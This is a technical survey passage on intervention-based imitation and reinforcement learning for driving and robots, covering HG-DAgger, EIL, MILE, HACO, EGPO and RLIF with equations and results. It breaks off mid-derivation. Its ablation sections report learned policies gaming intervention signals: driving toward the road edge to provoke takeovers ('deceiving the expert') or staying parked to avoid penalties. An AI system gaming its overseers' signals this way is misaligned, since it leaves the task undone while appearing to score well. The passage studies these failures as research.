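Robotics teams still use HG-DAgger much as Kelly and colleagues described it. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) apply it to a two-armed desktop robot in *Meituan-Robotics-0*, keeping only the human-controlled parts of successful episodes. After training on demonstrations alone, neither of the two models they compared could fold a garment within the two-minute limit. Adding corrections improved both substantially.

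In driving, HG-DAgger is more often a starting point or a comparison. Zhu and colleagues build their method for late takeovers on it. Zhong and colleagues consider human gating too costly to scale, and Hoque and colleagues object that someone has to watch the robot all the time. These objections matter less for a test car that needs a safety driver anyway, or for a production car whose owner is already supervising. With production cars, the concern is the quality of the corrections. Ren and colleagues point out that copying them directly can reinforce late responses.

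Some robotics teams handle late corrections by moving the robot back before the human takes over. In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026), which trains a robot hand with human-gated DAgger, the operator can choose a point in the last five seconds and start the correction there. *Meituan-Robotics-0* has a similar rewind and also uses the replaced segment as an example of what to avoid. This version beat plain HG-DAgger after every round of data collection on the task of plugging in an Ethernet cable, and reached 70% success. A safety driver can't return the car and the surrounding traffic to an earlier state, so a correction on the road has to start from wherever the mistake has already taken the car.

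## Learning from when the driver does not act: Expert Intervention Learning

HG-DAgger discards the data from periods when the policy drove by itself. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, proposed Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), which uses that data too. EIL labels every step of a drive, whoever was in control. A 2021 journal version added an experiment on inconsistent experts.

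### Three labels for one drive

EIL assumes that the driver regards a set G of state-action combinations as good enough. HG-DAgger's permitted set contains only states, whereas G also depends on what the car does in each state. For example, when the car is 20 metres behind a slowing van, firm braking may belong to G while coasting does not. The driver leaves the car alone while it stays in G, and takes over to bring it back as soon as it leaves.

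Nobody can observe G directly, so EIL learns a score Q(s, a) to mark its boundary. The score only has to be at or below a threshold B for acceptable driving and above B for unacceptable driving. Unlike a value function in reinforcement learning, it doesn't have to predict future rewards or penalties. The policy picks the action with the lowest score.

After each drive, the software labels the steps and turns each label into a constraint on the score:

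| Part of the drive | Label | Constraint | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated driving until shortly before the takeover | Good enough | Q(s, a) ≤ B | max(0, Q(s, a) − B) |
| Pre-takeover window | Bad | Q(s, a) > B | max(0, B − Q(s, a)) |
| Correction | To be copied | Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every other action a′ | Sum over a′ of max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)) |

These are hinge losses, which are zero while the constraint holds and grow in proportion to the violation. Suppose B = 0 and the policy brakes gently behind the van one second before the takeover, with a score of −0.4. That step has a loss of 0.4, so training pushes the score up. A minute earlier, the same gentle braking far from the van was good enough, so its score has to stay at or below zero. The score can satisfy both constraints only if it depends on the distance to the van.

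During the correction, the driver brakes hard. Lower scores are better, so if hard braking scores 0.3, gentle braking 0.1 and coasting 0.6, the loss is 0.2, because gentle braking still scores 0.2 better than what the driver did.

EIL can also give a step two labels. Just after a takeover, the driver is right to brake but the car is still too close, so EIL can also label the start of the correction as bad. Hard braking must then score above B but below every alternative, which makes it the least bad action in a bad state. This option is useful because the most dangerous second often comes after the takeover. Spencer and colleagues did not use it in their experiments because a skilled driver recovered quickly enough.

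The full objective is

minimise E[ℓ_B] + λ E[ℓ_C]

where ℓ_B is the loss from the good-enough and bad labels, ℓ_C is the loss from the corrections, and λ sets their relative weight. With a very large λ, EIL becomes HG-DAgger. With λ = 0, it learns only from the timing of takeovers. The experiments used λ = 1. After every round, the software adds the new labels to all the earlier ones and fits the score again.

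### A learner that recovers perfectly every time

Spencer and colleagues use a small example to show what can go wrong when a policy trains on corrections alone. The car starts in state s0 and can go left or right. If it goes right, the driver never needs to take over. If it goes left, it reaches s1, which the driver finds unacceptable, so the driver takes over and goes left from there.

HG-DAgger stores one example from this drive, "in s1, go left". It stores nothing about s0, where the mistake happened. There are four possible policies, and each gets one penalty point for every bad state and one for every recovery that differs from the driver's:

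| Choice in s0 | Choice in s1 | Penalty for bad states | Penalty for wrong recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 2 | 0 |
| Left | Right | 2 | 1 |
| Right | Left | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Right | 0 | 0 |

HG-DAgger's loss contains only the last column, where three policies tie at zero. One of them goes left in both s0 and s1. It copies the driver's recovery perfectly, but the driver has to take over on every run. More rounds don't help because each adds another copy of the example the policy already fits. EIL's loss also includes the penalty for bad states, which rules this policy out.

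In the van example, s0 is the moment the van's brake lights come on, and s1 is the moment the gap has become too short.

The example leaves out HG-DAgger's initial human drives, which might show a human going right from s0. The failure is therefore most likely when the mistake begins in a state that those drives do not include, such as a rare traffic situation.

### A stop button is enough, up to a point

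EIL's guarantee concerns the loss a policy incurs on the drives it produces itself. Behavioural cloning does little to limit this loss. Let ε be the average loss, over many rounds of training, of the best single score function chosen in hindsight. Then at least one of the trained policies has an expected loss of at most ε + γ on its own drives, where γ, the average regret, shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

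The guarantee holds because the best policy in the series is at least as good as the series' average, and that average exceeds ε by at most γ. The proof requires a loss that is convex in the parameters, as it is when the score is a weighted sum of features. A neural network can be trained on the same losses, but without the guarantee.

The same argument applies to each part of the loss alone. A learner that uses only ℓ_B needs no corrections, so a person with only a stop button can train it. If the learner uses only ℓ_C, as HG-DAgger does, the guarantee covers how well it imitates recoveries, but it may still do "arbitrarily poorly" at avoiding takeovers.

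However, the guarantee has a gap because the hinge losses have no margin. With B = 0, a function that scores every action 0 has zero loss, even though it does not distinguish good driving from bad. Requiring each constraint to hold by a small margin would exclude that solution.

A larger problem with the stop button is that avoiding takeovers may leave the task unspecified, as Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) show in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*. Srinivasa had also worked on EIL. In one of the paper's tests, a simulated supervisor stopped a lunar lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground. A learner trained only to avoid stops kept away from the ground and never landed.

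They measure how informative a supervisor is by taking all the policies that minimise takeovers and comparing how well the best and the worst of them do the real task. If the supervisor stops every departure from the ideal action, only the ideal policy remains, but a supervisor who prevents just one bad action leaves a huge range of policies, many of them useless. Pronovost and colleagues narrow the range by also penalising the learner for straying from an earlier policy, such as one cloned from human drives, and with this addition the lander touched down successfully. All their supervisors were programs. A safety driver who steps in only to prevent crashes is probably one of the less informative supervisors, since that driver would also have no reason to take over from a car that never pulls out of a side road.

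### A small car in a corridor

Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car that had to follow a rough path around a rectangular track without hitting anything. The path could have sharp turns or even run through obstacles. The car used lidar, a laser range sensor, to locate itself on a prepared map, and chose among 64 manoeuvres, each about three metres long. It scored every manoeuvre on four features: whether it crossed a boundary, how sharply it curved, how close it came to an obstacle and how far it strayed from the path. EIL learned only the weights of these features and a constant.

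The car chose a manoeuvre, carried out its first step, and then chose again. The software labelled the last 15 steps before a takeover as bad because each manoeuvre was 15 steps long. Spencer and colleagues reasoned that the car usually got into a bad state by following a plan of that length, which took longer than the human took to react. If the number of steps to label is chosen poorly, EIL behaves more like HG-DAgger.

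In simulation, EIL learned from fewer steps than cloning, DAgger or HG-DAgger, but the conditions favoured it. The simulated expert's score function used the same features as the learner's, and the expert took over whenever the score passed a fixed threshold, as EIL assumes.

On the real car with a human expert, HG-DAgger was quicker. These are the results for a sharp right turn, after every method had started from the same bad weights and one full example drive:

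| | Expert steps until collision-free | Total steps until collision-free | Jerkiness of final policy | Mean distance to obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | not reached in 1,680 | not reached in 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 m |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 m |
| Human | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 m |

EIL needed about 40% more steps of expert control and twice as much driving in total, but it steered more smoothly. HG-DAgger's final policy weaved through the corner, and its jerkiness, a measure of how fast the steering angle changes, was about 60% higher than EIL's. Spencer and colleagues attribute this to HG-DAgger's training data, which consist largely of abrupt recoveries. EIL also trained on the smooth driving that the human had allowed and on the swerves towards the wall that the human had interrupted. Smooth steering does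 not guarantee safety, however, since the cloned policy steered most smoothly of all and never learned to avoid collisions.

The comparison comes from one car and one corner, with no figures for how much the results varied. A few hundred steps probably wouldn't be enough to train a policy that drives from camera images and has millions of weights.

### The price of good enough

The human kept about 70% more distance from obstacles than EIL's policy did. At full size, the distances would be roughly 6.8 metres for the human and 4 metres for the policy.

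EIL's loss gives the policy little reason to keep more distance than the driver requires. In the stretches labelled good enough, the loss is zero whether a score is just below B or far below it. The policy still picks the lowest score it can find, but the labels don't show which of two acceptable manoeuvres is safer. The corrections could show this, but they begin where the car is already close to the wall.

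HG-DAgger does not use good-enough labels, yet its policy also drove much closer to the walls than the human did, so those labels cannot explain the whole difference. Both methods collected their corrections near the walls, which may matter more. The two policies differed by four centimetres, which is too little to interpret.

Spencer and colleagues deliberately settle for a lower standard, acceptable driving. They argue that learning the best action everywhere requires asking the expert everywhere, while finding the boundary of acceptable driving takes far fewer questions. The lower standard also allows for different driving styles. If the driver would have braked behind a stopped van but doesn't intervene while the policy steers around it safely, EIL counts the steering as good enough.

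A safety driver with a foot over the brake may tolerate a gap that would be too short with nobody on board. EIL learns that this gap is acceptable, but its labels cannot record that it was acceptable only because someone was ready to step in.

### Strict, lenient and inconsistent drivers

Since the driver's tolerance defines G, drivers with different tolerances produce different policies. In simulation, Spencer and colleagues could set the expert's tolerance exactly. They tried five settings and measured the learner's error after 200 time steps. An intermediate tolerance worked best, with low error and few demands on the expert.

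A very strict expert hardly lets the learner drive, so the learner makes few mistakes of its own and sees little variety. In the extreme case, EIL becomes behavioural cloning. A very lenient expert almost never steps in, so the learner receives neither corrections nor any sign that it did something wrong. In Wayve's simulator, stepping in at the first signs of trouble had helped. EIL's result suggests that early takeovers stop helping when they come so early that the learner no longer experiences its own mistakes.

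Spencer and colleagues advise experts to intervene less if they can be patient. This advice suits a small car in a corridor. On a public road, patience lets mistakes develop, and a safety driver may not be able to responsibly adopt the level of tolerance that trains the policy fastest.

Inconsistent interventions do more lasting harm. For the real-car test, the team had trained the human to take over at about the same level of danger each time. The 2021 experiment used a less reliable expert, a neural network that had learned to play a simulated racing game. The learner saw a small, simplified image of the track and chose to steer left, right or straight on. The expert often gave very different scores to similar-looking states, so some bad states were labeled good and some good states were labeled bad. EIL and HG-DAgger both learned faster than DAgger at first but then stopped improving.

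The guarantee helps explain this. When two similar states have opposite labels, no score function can satisfy both, so ε stays high no matter how many rounds follow. Spencer and colleagues expect a novice human to have a similar effect, though they did not test one. A company that pools recordings from many safety drivers could face the same contradictions even if each driver were consistent, because one driver might accept a gap that would make another brake.

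### MILE: how likely was a takeover?

EIL counts the driving as good enough whenever the driver does not take over. Korkmaz and Bıyık instead treat the absence of a takeover as evidence of varying strength. Their method, MILE (model-based intervention learning), estimates how likely a person was to take over in each state and compares this estimate with what the person did.

Their example is a robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a worktop. A person watching is more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, because the likely outcome is worse. The person also has to predict what the robot will do, since by the time its action is visible it has already begun. MILE combines these considerations in one formula:

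P(takeover) = Φ(Q(s, a_h) − E[Q(s, a_r)] − c)

Here a_h is the action the human would take, a_r is the action the human expects from the robot, and Q is the value of each action, where higher is better. The constant c is the effort of taking over. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability.

Suppose hard braking is worth 2 points more than what the driver expects from the policy, and c is 1. The driver then takes over with probability Φ(1), or 84%. If the advantage is only half a point, the probability falls to Φ(−0.5), or 31%. When taking over requires a lot of effort, drivers let moderately bad behaviour pass, so the lack of a takeover is weaker evidence that they approve.

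MILE assumes that people choose an action with probability proportional to e^Q. The difference in value between two actions then equals the difference between their log probabilities. The policy network already provides such probabilities, so MILE doesn't need Q itself. A second network, the mental model, represents what the human expects the robot to do.

The loss has two equally weighted parts. One compares the predicted probability of a takeover with whether the human took over at each step, and trains both networks. The other trains only the policy, to make the human's corrections more probable. If the human does not take over where the formula predicted a takeover, training can reduce the loss by making the robot's expected behaviour more probable under the policy. The policy can therefore learn from steps without a takeover, without being trained to copy the robot's last action exactly.

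Korkmaz and Bıyık tested MILE on a simulated lunar lander and three simulated tasks for a robot arm. After 15 episodes, it did best or tied for best on all four, measured by reward on the lander and success rate on the arm tasks. In a longer test on two of the tasks, within ten rounds it matched the expert that corrected it, and it then did better. But the simulated humans decided when to take over according to MILE's own formula, so these tests show how well the method works when its assumptions hold.

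The tests with real people are more informative. A robot arm had to push an eight-sided block through a closely fitting hole, starting from a policy that could not do it. After four rounds with three corrected attempts each, MILE succeeded 80% of the time, while HG-DAgger and the other imitation methods barely improved. In a study with ten participants, MILE's formula predicted takeovers better than an ordinary neural network. Korkmaz and Bıyık did not test MILE on driving or compare it with EIL.

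They acknowledge two weaknesses. The formula assumes that people predict the robot's behaviour accurately, which a safety driver may not do on the first day with a new version of the software. It also uses only the current state, whereas people may wait to see whether a mistake resolves itself.

Later evidence suggests that the waiting matters. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people step in after progress stalls, and built a simulated supervisor that compares the state's current value with its value a few steps earlier. They ranked six learning methods by how well each did with this supervisor, and the order exactly matched the one from real people. The order from a simulated supervisor that reacted to single bad actions matched less closely.

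Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, examined 876 corrections that 120 people had made to a robot arm. They trained a model on the assumption that the robot's behaviour gets steadily worse until the takeover, and it predicted when people would step in with an average error of about a second. It did better than a version of MILE adapted for the purpose, and its predictions got worse when the earlier values were shuffled. EIL's pre-takeover window fits this pattern better than MILE's single state because it assigns blame to a stretch of driving. But EIL gives all 15 steps in the window the same label, although the early ones may have been nearly acceptable.

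## Charging the learner for takeovers: Human-AI Copilot Optimization

EIL attributes a takeover to a fixed number of steps before it. Reinforcement learning can avoid choosing that number by penalizing the policy at the takeover and letting the value function propagate the penalty to earlier steps. Most methods that do this also use a hand-written reward for good driving. Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO) uses no such reward and learns only from takeovers and corrections. HACO depends heavily on the penalty. In two failed experiments, a car trained without it drove to the edge of the road, and a car trained with a cruder version stayed at its starting point.

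### A penalty on top of an ordinary reward

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Intervention Aided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Practical Policy Optimization in Navigation*, trained a drone to find its way between walls and buckets. The reward at each step was

r = max(5 + 20v_d − 50v², 0)

where v is the drone's speed in metres per second and v_d is the part of that speed directed at the goal. Flying straight at the goal at 0.2 metres per second earns 7 points, the maximum, and hovering earns 5. The software subtracted 5 points for every step on which the expert was in control. Such a step therefore earned at most 2 points, which is less than hovering.

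The penalty teaches the policy to stay out of states where the expert would take over, but not how to get out of them. Training leaves the expert's steps out of the reward-based updates because the policy did not choose those actions. Wang and colleagues therefore added a term that trains the policy to copy the expert's actions. In simulated tests without the expert, the drone trained with both terms never collided, while the drone trained on the penalty alone collided in 42% of tests. The penalty-only drone had performed acceptably with the expert standing by, so counting takeovers would not have revealed the problem.

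The expert in these simulations was a program that had learned from human supervisors when to step in. It prevented about 95% of collisions, and Wang and colleagues excluded the flights that still ended in one from training. The drone therefore learned to avoid obstacles without training on any collisions. It also kept further away from obstacles than a drone trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, which did train on collisions and still collided in 22.5% of tests. In this case, learning to avoid takeovers did teach the drone to avoid danger, provided it also copied the recoveries.

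In *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021) used a similar penalty for two simulated driving tasks, a left turn into traffic and steering through a traffic jam. Reaching the goal added 10 points to the reward, while a collision or a takeover subtracted 10. They penalized only the first step of each takeover, since the human is responsible for the states that follow. A takeover is therefore penalized as heavily as the crash it may have prevented, and a single takeover cancels the reward for reaching the goal. *Pre-trained Transformer-Enabled Strategies with Human-Guided Fine-Tuning for End-to-end Navigation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) also adds a constant takeover penalty to an ordinary driving reward.

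The same group's Hug-DRL, short for human-guidance-based deep reinforcement learning, has no takeover penalty. In Wu, Huang and colleagues (2023), *Toward Human-in-the-Loop AI*, takeovers change the policy's loss instead:

−Q(s, a) + I ω (a − π(s))²

Here I is 1 while the human drives and 0 otherwise. The last term pulls the policy towards the human's action with a weight of

ω = ρ^k (max[exp(Q(s, a_h) − Q(s, π(s))), 1] − 1)

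where a_h is the human's action, k is the number of the training episode and ρ is slightly below one. If the critic scores the human's action one point above the policy's, the bracket equals about 1.7. If it scores the human's action lower, the bracket is zero and the policy ignores the correction. The weight also fades as training goes on, because the policy should need less help.

Forty people took part in the simulator experiments, including five without a driving licence. Wu and colleagues concluded that the method does not require particular expertise. A takeover began when the person turned the wheel by more than five degrees and ended once the steering angle had not changed for 0.2 seconds. A person who held the wheel steady to keep the car on a good course would therefore have handed control back.

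### A limit on overrides

Expert Guided Policy Optimization (EGPO), the algorithm by Peng and colleagues in which a trained program overrides the learner, sets a limit instead of a fixed penalty. The reward pays for progress along the route and adds 20 points on arrival. The limit is 20 overridden steps per drive, and every step under the expert's control counts. One critic estimates future reward and another, Q_C, estimates future overrides. The policy's loss includes

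λ (Q_C(s, a) − C)

where C is the limit and λ the price of exceeding it.

Peng and colleagues found the usual way of adjusting λ unstable because λ overshoots and then swings back. They used a controller that also reacts to the current size of the excess and how fast it is changing. Without this controller, the share of successful drives fell from 0.85 to 0.67.

That 0.85 almost equalled the expert's 0.86, on roads the learner had not trained on and with no one to override it. The learner also had fewer collisions per drive than the expert, 0.56 against 1.26. It earned less reward when Peng and colleagues used weaker experts, programs that succeeded in only 60% or 30% of drives. They suspect that these experts' erratic overrides disrupted its learning.

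Peng and colleagues also set the driving reward to zero throughout training, so the learner learned only from the expert's overrides. It still succeeded in 79% of drives. The hand-written reward contributed surprisingly little, at least when the expert was a competent program.

### HACO's proxy value

*Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) removes the driving reward and replaces the program with a person. The person sits at a steering wheel in front of a simulated road and presses a paddle to take over the driving. The policy keeps proposing actions during the takeover, so the recording contains both the human's action a_h and the policy's rejected action a_n for the same state.

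In each state, HACO trains the policy to maximise

Q(s, a) − α log π(a|s) − Q_int(s, a)

Q is a proxy value used in place of the missing reward. The middle term, weighted by α, encourages the policy to vary its actions. Q_int is the expected future penalty for takeovers.

The proxy value has this loss:

(y − Q(s, â))² + I [Q(s, a_n) − Q(s, a_h)]

y = γ E[Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′)]

Here â is the action the car carried out, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the action the policy would choose there. I is again 1 while the human drives.

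Suppose the policy proposes gentle braking behind the van, and the driver takes over and brakes hard. The bracket shrinks when the score for gentle braking falls and the score for hard braking rises. If y stays fixed, the loss for this step is smallest when hard braking scores half a point above y. The bracket sets no lower limit on the score for gentle braking, so only the network's other training examples keep it from falling further.

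Here y contains no reward for the step, so the loss does not include progress, arrival or collisions. Apart from the bonus for varied actions, all value comes from comparing the human's action with the one the policy proposed. The squared term then spreads this value to earlier states. With HACO's γ of 0.99, an advantage of half a point is still worth about 0.45 points ten steps earlier.

The bonus for varied actions helps this spreading. A policy that settles on one way of driving too soon will rarely reach states where the human's actions have raised the score, so the states leading to them will gain little. Li and colleagues want the car to try many of the actions that the human permits.

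### A cost that depends on direction

HACO charges the policy once per takeover, on the first step. The amount depends on the angle between the two actions:

C(s, a_n) = 1 − (a_n · a_h) / (‖a_n‖ ‖a_h‖)

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two actions point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Q_int adds up the discounted costs of all future takeovers:

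Q_int(s, a) = C(s, a) + γ E[Q_int(s′, a′)]

Suppose an action is a pair of numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration, where negative acceleration means braking. The driver behind the van brakes as hard as possible without steering, so the action is (0, −1). The table gives the cost for several actions the policy might have proposed.

| Policy's proposal | Steering, acceleration | Takeover cost |
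|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | (0, −1) | 0 |
| Gentle braking | (0, −0.1) | 0 |
| Gentle braking with slight steering | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.29 |
| Slight steering only | (0.1, 0) | 1 |
| Gentle acceleration | (0, 0.1) | 2 |
| Full acceleration | (0, 1) | 2 |

The cost measure ignores how strong an action is, which is often what matters in an emergency. If the policy proposes braking at a tenth of the necessary strength, the cost is zero. The cost is also zero if the driver turns the wheel hard to the left to avoid a cyclist and the policy proposed a barely noticeable left turn. When braking is needed, gentle acceleration has the same cost as full acceleration. The proxy value partly makes up for this, since it is still trained to score the driver's hard braking above the policy's gentle braking.

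Li and colleagues chose this cost because people react late. By the time the human takes over, the policy may already have started to respond correctly. A flat cost of 1 per takeover would penalize that correct action, while the cosine cost does not.

But it may also leave the earlier mistake unpenalized. If the policy ignores the van's brake lights for two seconds and has just started to brake when the driver takes over, the cost is zero and Q_int has no cost to propagate back. If the policy had still been accelerating, the cost would have been 2, and at ten steps per second, about 82% of it would have reached the decision made two seconds earlier. So the cost assigned to a mistake depends on what the policy is doing when the human reacts to it.

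### Fifty minutes of supervised driving

The experiments used MetaDrive, a simulator that generates road networks with traffic, cones and broken-down cars. Li and colleagues trained each policy on 50 scenes and tested it without human help on 50 others. The policy received the car's own state, directions to the destination and 240 lidar-like distance measurements. HACO trained for 30,000 steps, or about 50 minutes. The human drove for about 8,316 of those steps, more than a quarter.

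| Method | Training steps | Safety violations in training | Violations per test drive | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | – | – | 0.16 | 0.98 |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward | 1,000,000 | about 2,760 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Behavioural cloning | 36,000 | – | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 38 | 2.38 | 0.04 |
| Intervention-weighted regression | 50,000 | 77 | 3.39 | 0.64 |
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

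A safety violation is a collision with a vehicle or an obstacle. The reward-trained policy in the table used soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, with a penalty for collisions subtracted from its reward. It was the most successful of the reward-based methods.

HACO matched the reward-trained policy's success rate with about a thirtieth of the driving, but it did not drive more safely in the test. Both policies had four to five times as many collisions as the human. The reward-trained policy's success rate varied more between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.18 compared with HACO's 0.04.

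The reward-trained policy had almost a hundred times as many training collisions as HACO, mostly because it trained for longer. Per 1,000 steps, HACO had about one collision and the reward-trained policy had 2.8. Comparing these rates is somewhat unfair to HACO, since a learner's first 30,000 steps tend to be its worst. Still, HACO had about 30 collisions in 50 minutes with a human on guard, which would be unacceptable on a real road.

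HG-DAgger did far worse here than in Kelly and colleagues' tests. It started with a policy cloned from 30,000 recorded human steps, followed by four rounds of 5,000 steps each. Intervention-weighted regression had the same schedule and reached 0.64, so Li and colleagues attribute HG-DAgger's failure to the small weight it gave to the corrections. Each of these two methods ran only once, so the exact figures may not mean much.

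Li and colleagues ran HACO itself three times. One person took part in each experiment, so it is unclear how much the results depend on who is supervising. The method also worked in CARLA, another driving simulator, with an overhead image of the road as input. After 8,000 steps, HACO completed 35% of drives in a town it had not trained in, the same share as a reward-trained policy after 500,000 steps. HACO had about 12 safety violations, compared with 81 for the other policy.

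There is also a theoretical limit on the danger during training. Let ε be the chance that the human takes an unsafe action, κ a limit on the unsafe actions that the human fails to stop, and K the size of the range of actions that the human permits. The expected discounted number of failures V then satisfies

V ≤ [ε + κ + γεK / (1 − γ)] / (1 − γ)

The published formula squares ε in the last term, but the steps of the proof lead to the version above. With γ = 0.99, ε = κ = 0.001 and K = 1, the limit is about ten failures, which is too loose to show that a car is safe. The limit also applies only while the human is supervising. How the policy drives alone depends on what it has learned from the takeovers, which Li and colleagues tested by removing parts of the method.

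### The car that drove to the edge of the road

Without Q_int, the policy still learned from the human's corrections but received no penalty for causing them. It learned to drive straight towards the edge of the road. The human kept taking over during training to keep the car on the road, but nobody took over in the test, and the car completed none of its drives.

This outcome is likely because HACO learns its proxy value mainly from places where the human takes over. When the car approaches the edge and the human steers it back, the bracket in the loss raises the score of the human's action there. Actions in the middle of the lane get no such increase because the human doesn't intervene. The higher scores near the edge then spread back to the actions that lead there. The loss also lowers the score of the action the human overrode, but not necessarily the scores of the earlier actions that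 brought the car close to the edge.

Li and colleagues explain that the proxy value reflects how well the human and the policy drive together. A policy that needs constant rescue can score well because the human does the difficult part.

EIL labels driving as good enough when the safety driver does not take over. HACO's proxy value has no such label, so on its own it gives no credit for the absence of a takeover. Q_int adds that credit by making a state more attractive when takeovers are unlikely to follow.

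The same failure appeared in EGPO. When Peng and colleagues removed the limit on overrides, the number of overrides became extremely high and the car learned to drive straight towards the road's boundary. It failed every test drive in all five runs. The mechanism is simpler here, because EGPO credits the learner with the driving reward that the expert earns. An algorithm that maximises estimated value will favour takeovers whenever they raise the estimate, so the learner needs no model of the expert to do what Peng and colleagues describe as deceiving the expert.

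Li and colleagues ran their version of the experiment only once, with one person. But EGPO's five runs with a program as the expert had the same result, so the failure is unlikely to have been due to chance or to that particular person.

### The car that stayed at its starting point

In another experiment, Li and colleagues kept Q_int but replaced the cosine cost with a flat cost of 1 per takeover. The policy learned to stay where it started, and again completed none of its test drives.

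They again attribute this to delayed human reactions, arguing that the policy cannot learn which way of driving leads to fewer takeovers if the cost is as high for good actions as for bad ones.

Standing still can have a lower expected cost than driving. Suppose a half-trained policy provokes a takeover on 2% of steps whenever it moves. With a flat cost of 1 per takeover and γ = 0.99, its expected future cost is 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2. A stationary car incurs no cost as long as the human leaves it alone. HACO gives no reward for progress that could outweigh this difference, and the proxy value may be too weak to do so early in training.

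The human may take over to get a stationary car moving. With a flat cost, the policy's penalty is then 1, the same as for a takeover while the car is moving. With the cosine cost, the penalty is 2 if the policy proposes braking while the human accelerates, but almost 0 if the car is moving and the policy was already steering roughly the right way. The cosine cost therefore penalizes standing still more than clumsy driving, which is probably part of why it works.

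A parked car needs almost no takeovers. It also had fewer collisions than the finished HACO policy, with 0.42 safety violations per drive compared with 0.79. Other vehicles may have caused those 0.42 by driving into it. Of the three measures, only the success rate, which was zero, shows that the parked car is useless.

This experiment also ran only once, and unlike the failure at the road's edge, it has no counterpart in EGPO. Other flat penalties have not had this effect. Wu and colleagues subtracted a fixed 10 points per takeover, but they also rewarded reaching the goal and penalised driving at the wrong speed. In Wang and colleagues' simulation, the drone trained on collisions instead of takeovers did get stuck in a blind alley, where it hovered. Hovering gave it 5 of the possible 7 points per step, so it had little to gain by looking for a way out.

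### How often the human steps in

Li and colleagues also varied how the human supervised. When the person took over less often but drove for longer each time, the policy succeeded in 40% of its test drives, compared with 83% for frequent, short takeovers. HACO assigns a cost only to the first step of each takeover, so one long takeover produces a single cost where several short ones would produce several. The policy also gets fewer chances to drive again after a correction and find out whether the human now accepts its driving.

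This result also comes from a single run, but it matters for using HACO outside a simulator. A safety driver on a public road takes over rarely and has good reason to keep control until the danger has clearly passed. HACO, however, did best with a person who was in control more than a quarter of the time and repeatedly handed control back.

### Slow driving and frequent yielding

The full method avoids both failures, and its learned values suggest that it learns more than where people tend to take over. Li and colleagues mapped the proxy value for four traffic scenes. It was low around a car merging into the lane and around a group of traffic cones, although training included no collision signal. In a third scene, the policy passed a vehicle on the right, as the human preferred, and the proxy value was much higher on that side. Four scenes cannot show how reliable these values are, but the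 values are consistent with the policy's ability to avoid most obstacles on roads it had never seen.

Li and colleagues report that the trained policy drives slowly and often yields at junctions. They attribute this to the corrections, because a person who takes over in a risky situation usually slows the car down, and the policy learns to do the same. The takeover cost may add to the effect, since a slow car gives the human fewer reasons to step in, but they did not test this. The score includes points for speed, so the policy's caution probably also explains why it scored 349 and the reward-trained policy scored 387, even though the two completed about the same share of drives. EGPO, which learned from a program and kept a reward for progress, drove at 27.5 km/h in its tests, while a policy cloned from the same program drove at 15 km/h.

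## A penalty for each takeover and no other reward: RLIF

HACO learns from both the human's corrections and a penalty for each takeover. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses only the penalty. Its method, reinforcement learning from intervention feedback, has no reward for progress or safety and no term that trains the policy to copy the human.

Luo and colleagues motivate RLIF with the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. The braking is good evidence that something went wrong, but it is a poor example of how to drive. They argue that spotting a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. A policy trained on the timing of takeovers might therefore learn to drive better than the person supervising it.

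### The reward and the parked car

The reward is −1 on the last step before a takeover and 0 on every other step, including those when the human drives. The human can hand back control after a few steps and take over again later in the same episode. All of these steps go into one dataset, along with a few demonstrations that also have a reward of 0. An off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions that the current policy did not choose, then trains the policy on this dataset. Luo and colleagues used RLPD, a version of soft actor-critic built to combine old recordings with new experience. They did not have to modify it because RLIF only changes the rewards.

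As in HACO, the critic carries the penalty back to earlier decisions. All the experiments used γ = 0.99. For a car that makes ten decisions per second, the penalties look like this:

| What lies ahead | Discounted penalty |
|---|---|
| One takeover in 50 steps (5 seconds) | 0.61 |
| One takeover in 100 steps (10 seconds) | 0.37 |
| A takeover every 100 steps, without end | 0.58 |
| One takeover in 600 steps (1 minute) | 0.002 |
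| Good driving that nobody interrupts | 0 |
| A parked car that nobody takes over | 0 |

A parked car and a perfect driver both score zero, the best possible score, but parking is far easier to learn. HACO's flat-cost car could avoid the cost in the same way, and it stayed at its starting point.

Parking avoids the largest penalty early in training. If a policy provokes a takeover every ten seconds, parking avoids a penalty of 0.58. Once takeovers are a minute apart, it avoids only 0.002, which errors in the critic's estimates can easily outweigh. But the penalty then also provides very little training signal for better driving.

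### When the human is supposed to take over

The parked car scores zero only if the human leaves it alone. RLIF rests on the assumption that the human's choice of when to take over tracks how badly the policy is behaving. Luo and colleagues model a human with two separate abilities: a way of acting, π_exp, which may be poor, and a sense of how good an action is, Q_ref. The probability of a takeover is

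β if Q_ref(s, π_exp(s)) > Q_ref(s, π(s)) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise

where δ is the shortfall that the human tolerates. With β = 0.95, a typical value in the experiments, the human lets 5% of bad actions pass and interrupts 5% of acceptable ones.

Under this model, Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best possible one. Let V* be the value of the best policy under the true reward, which the learner never sees. V_exp is the value of the human's own way of acting, and V_ref that of the policy behind the human's judgement. The learned policy's value V then satisfies

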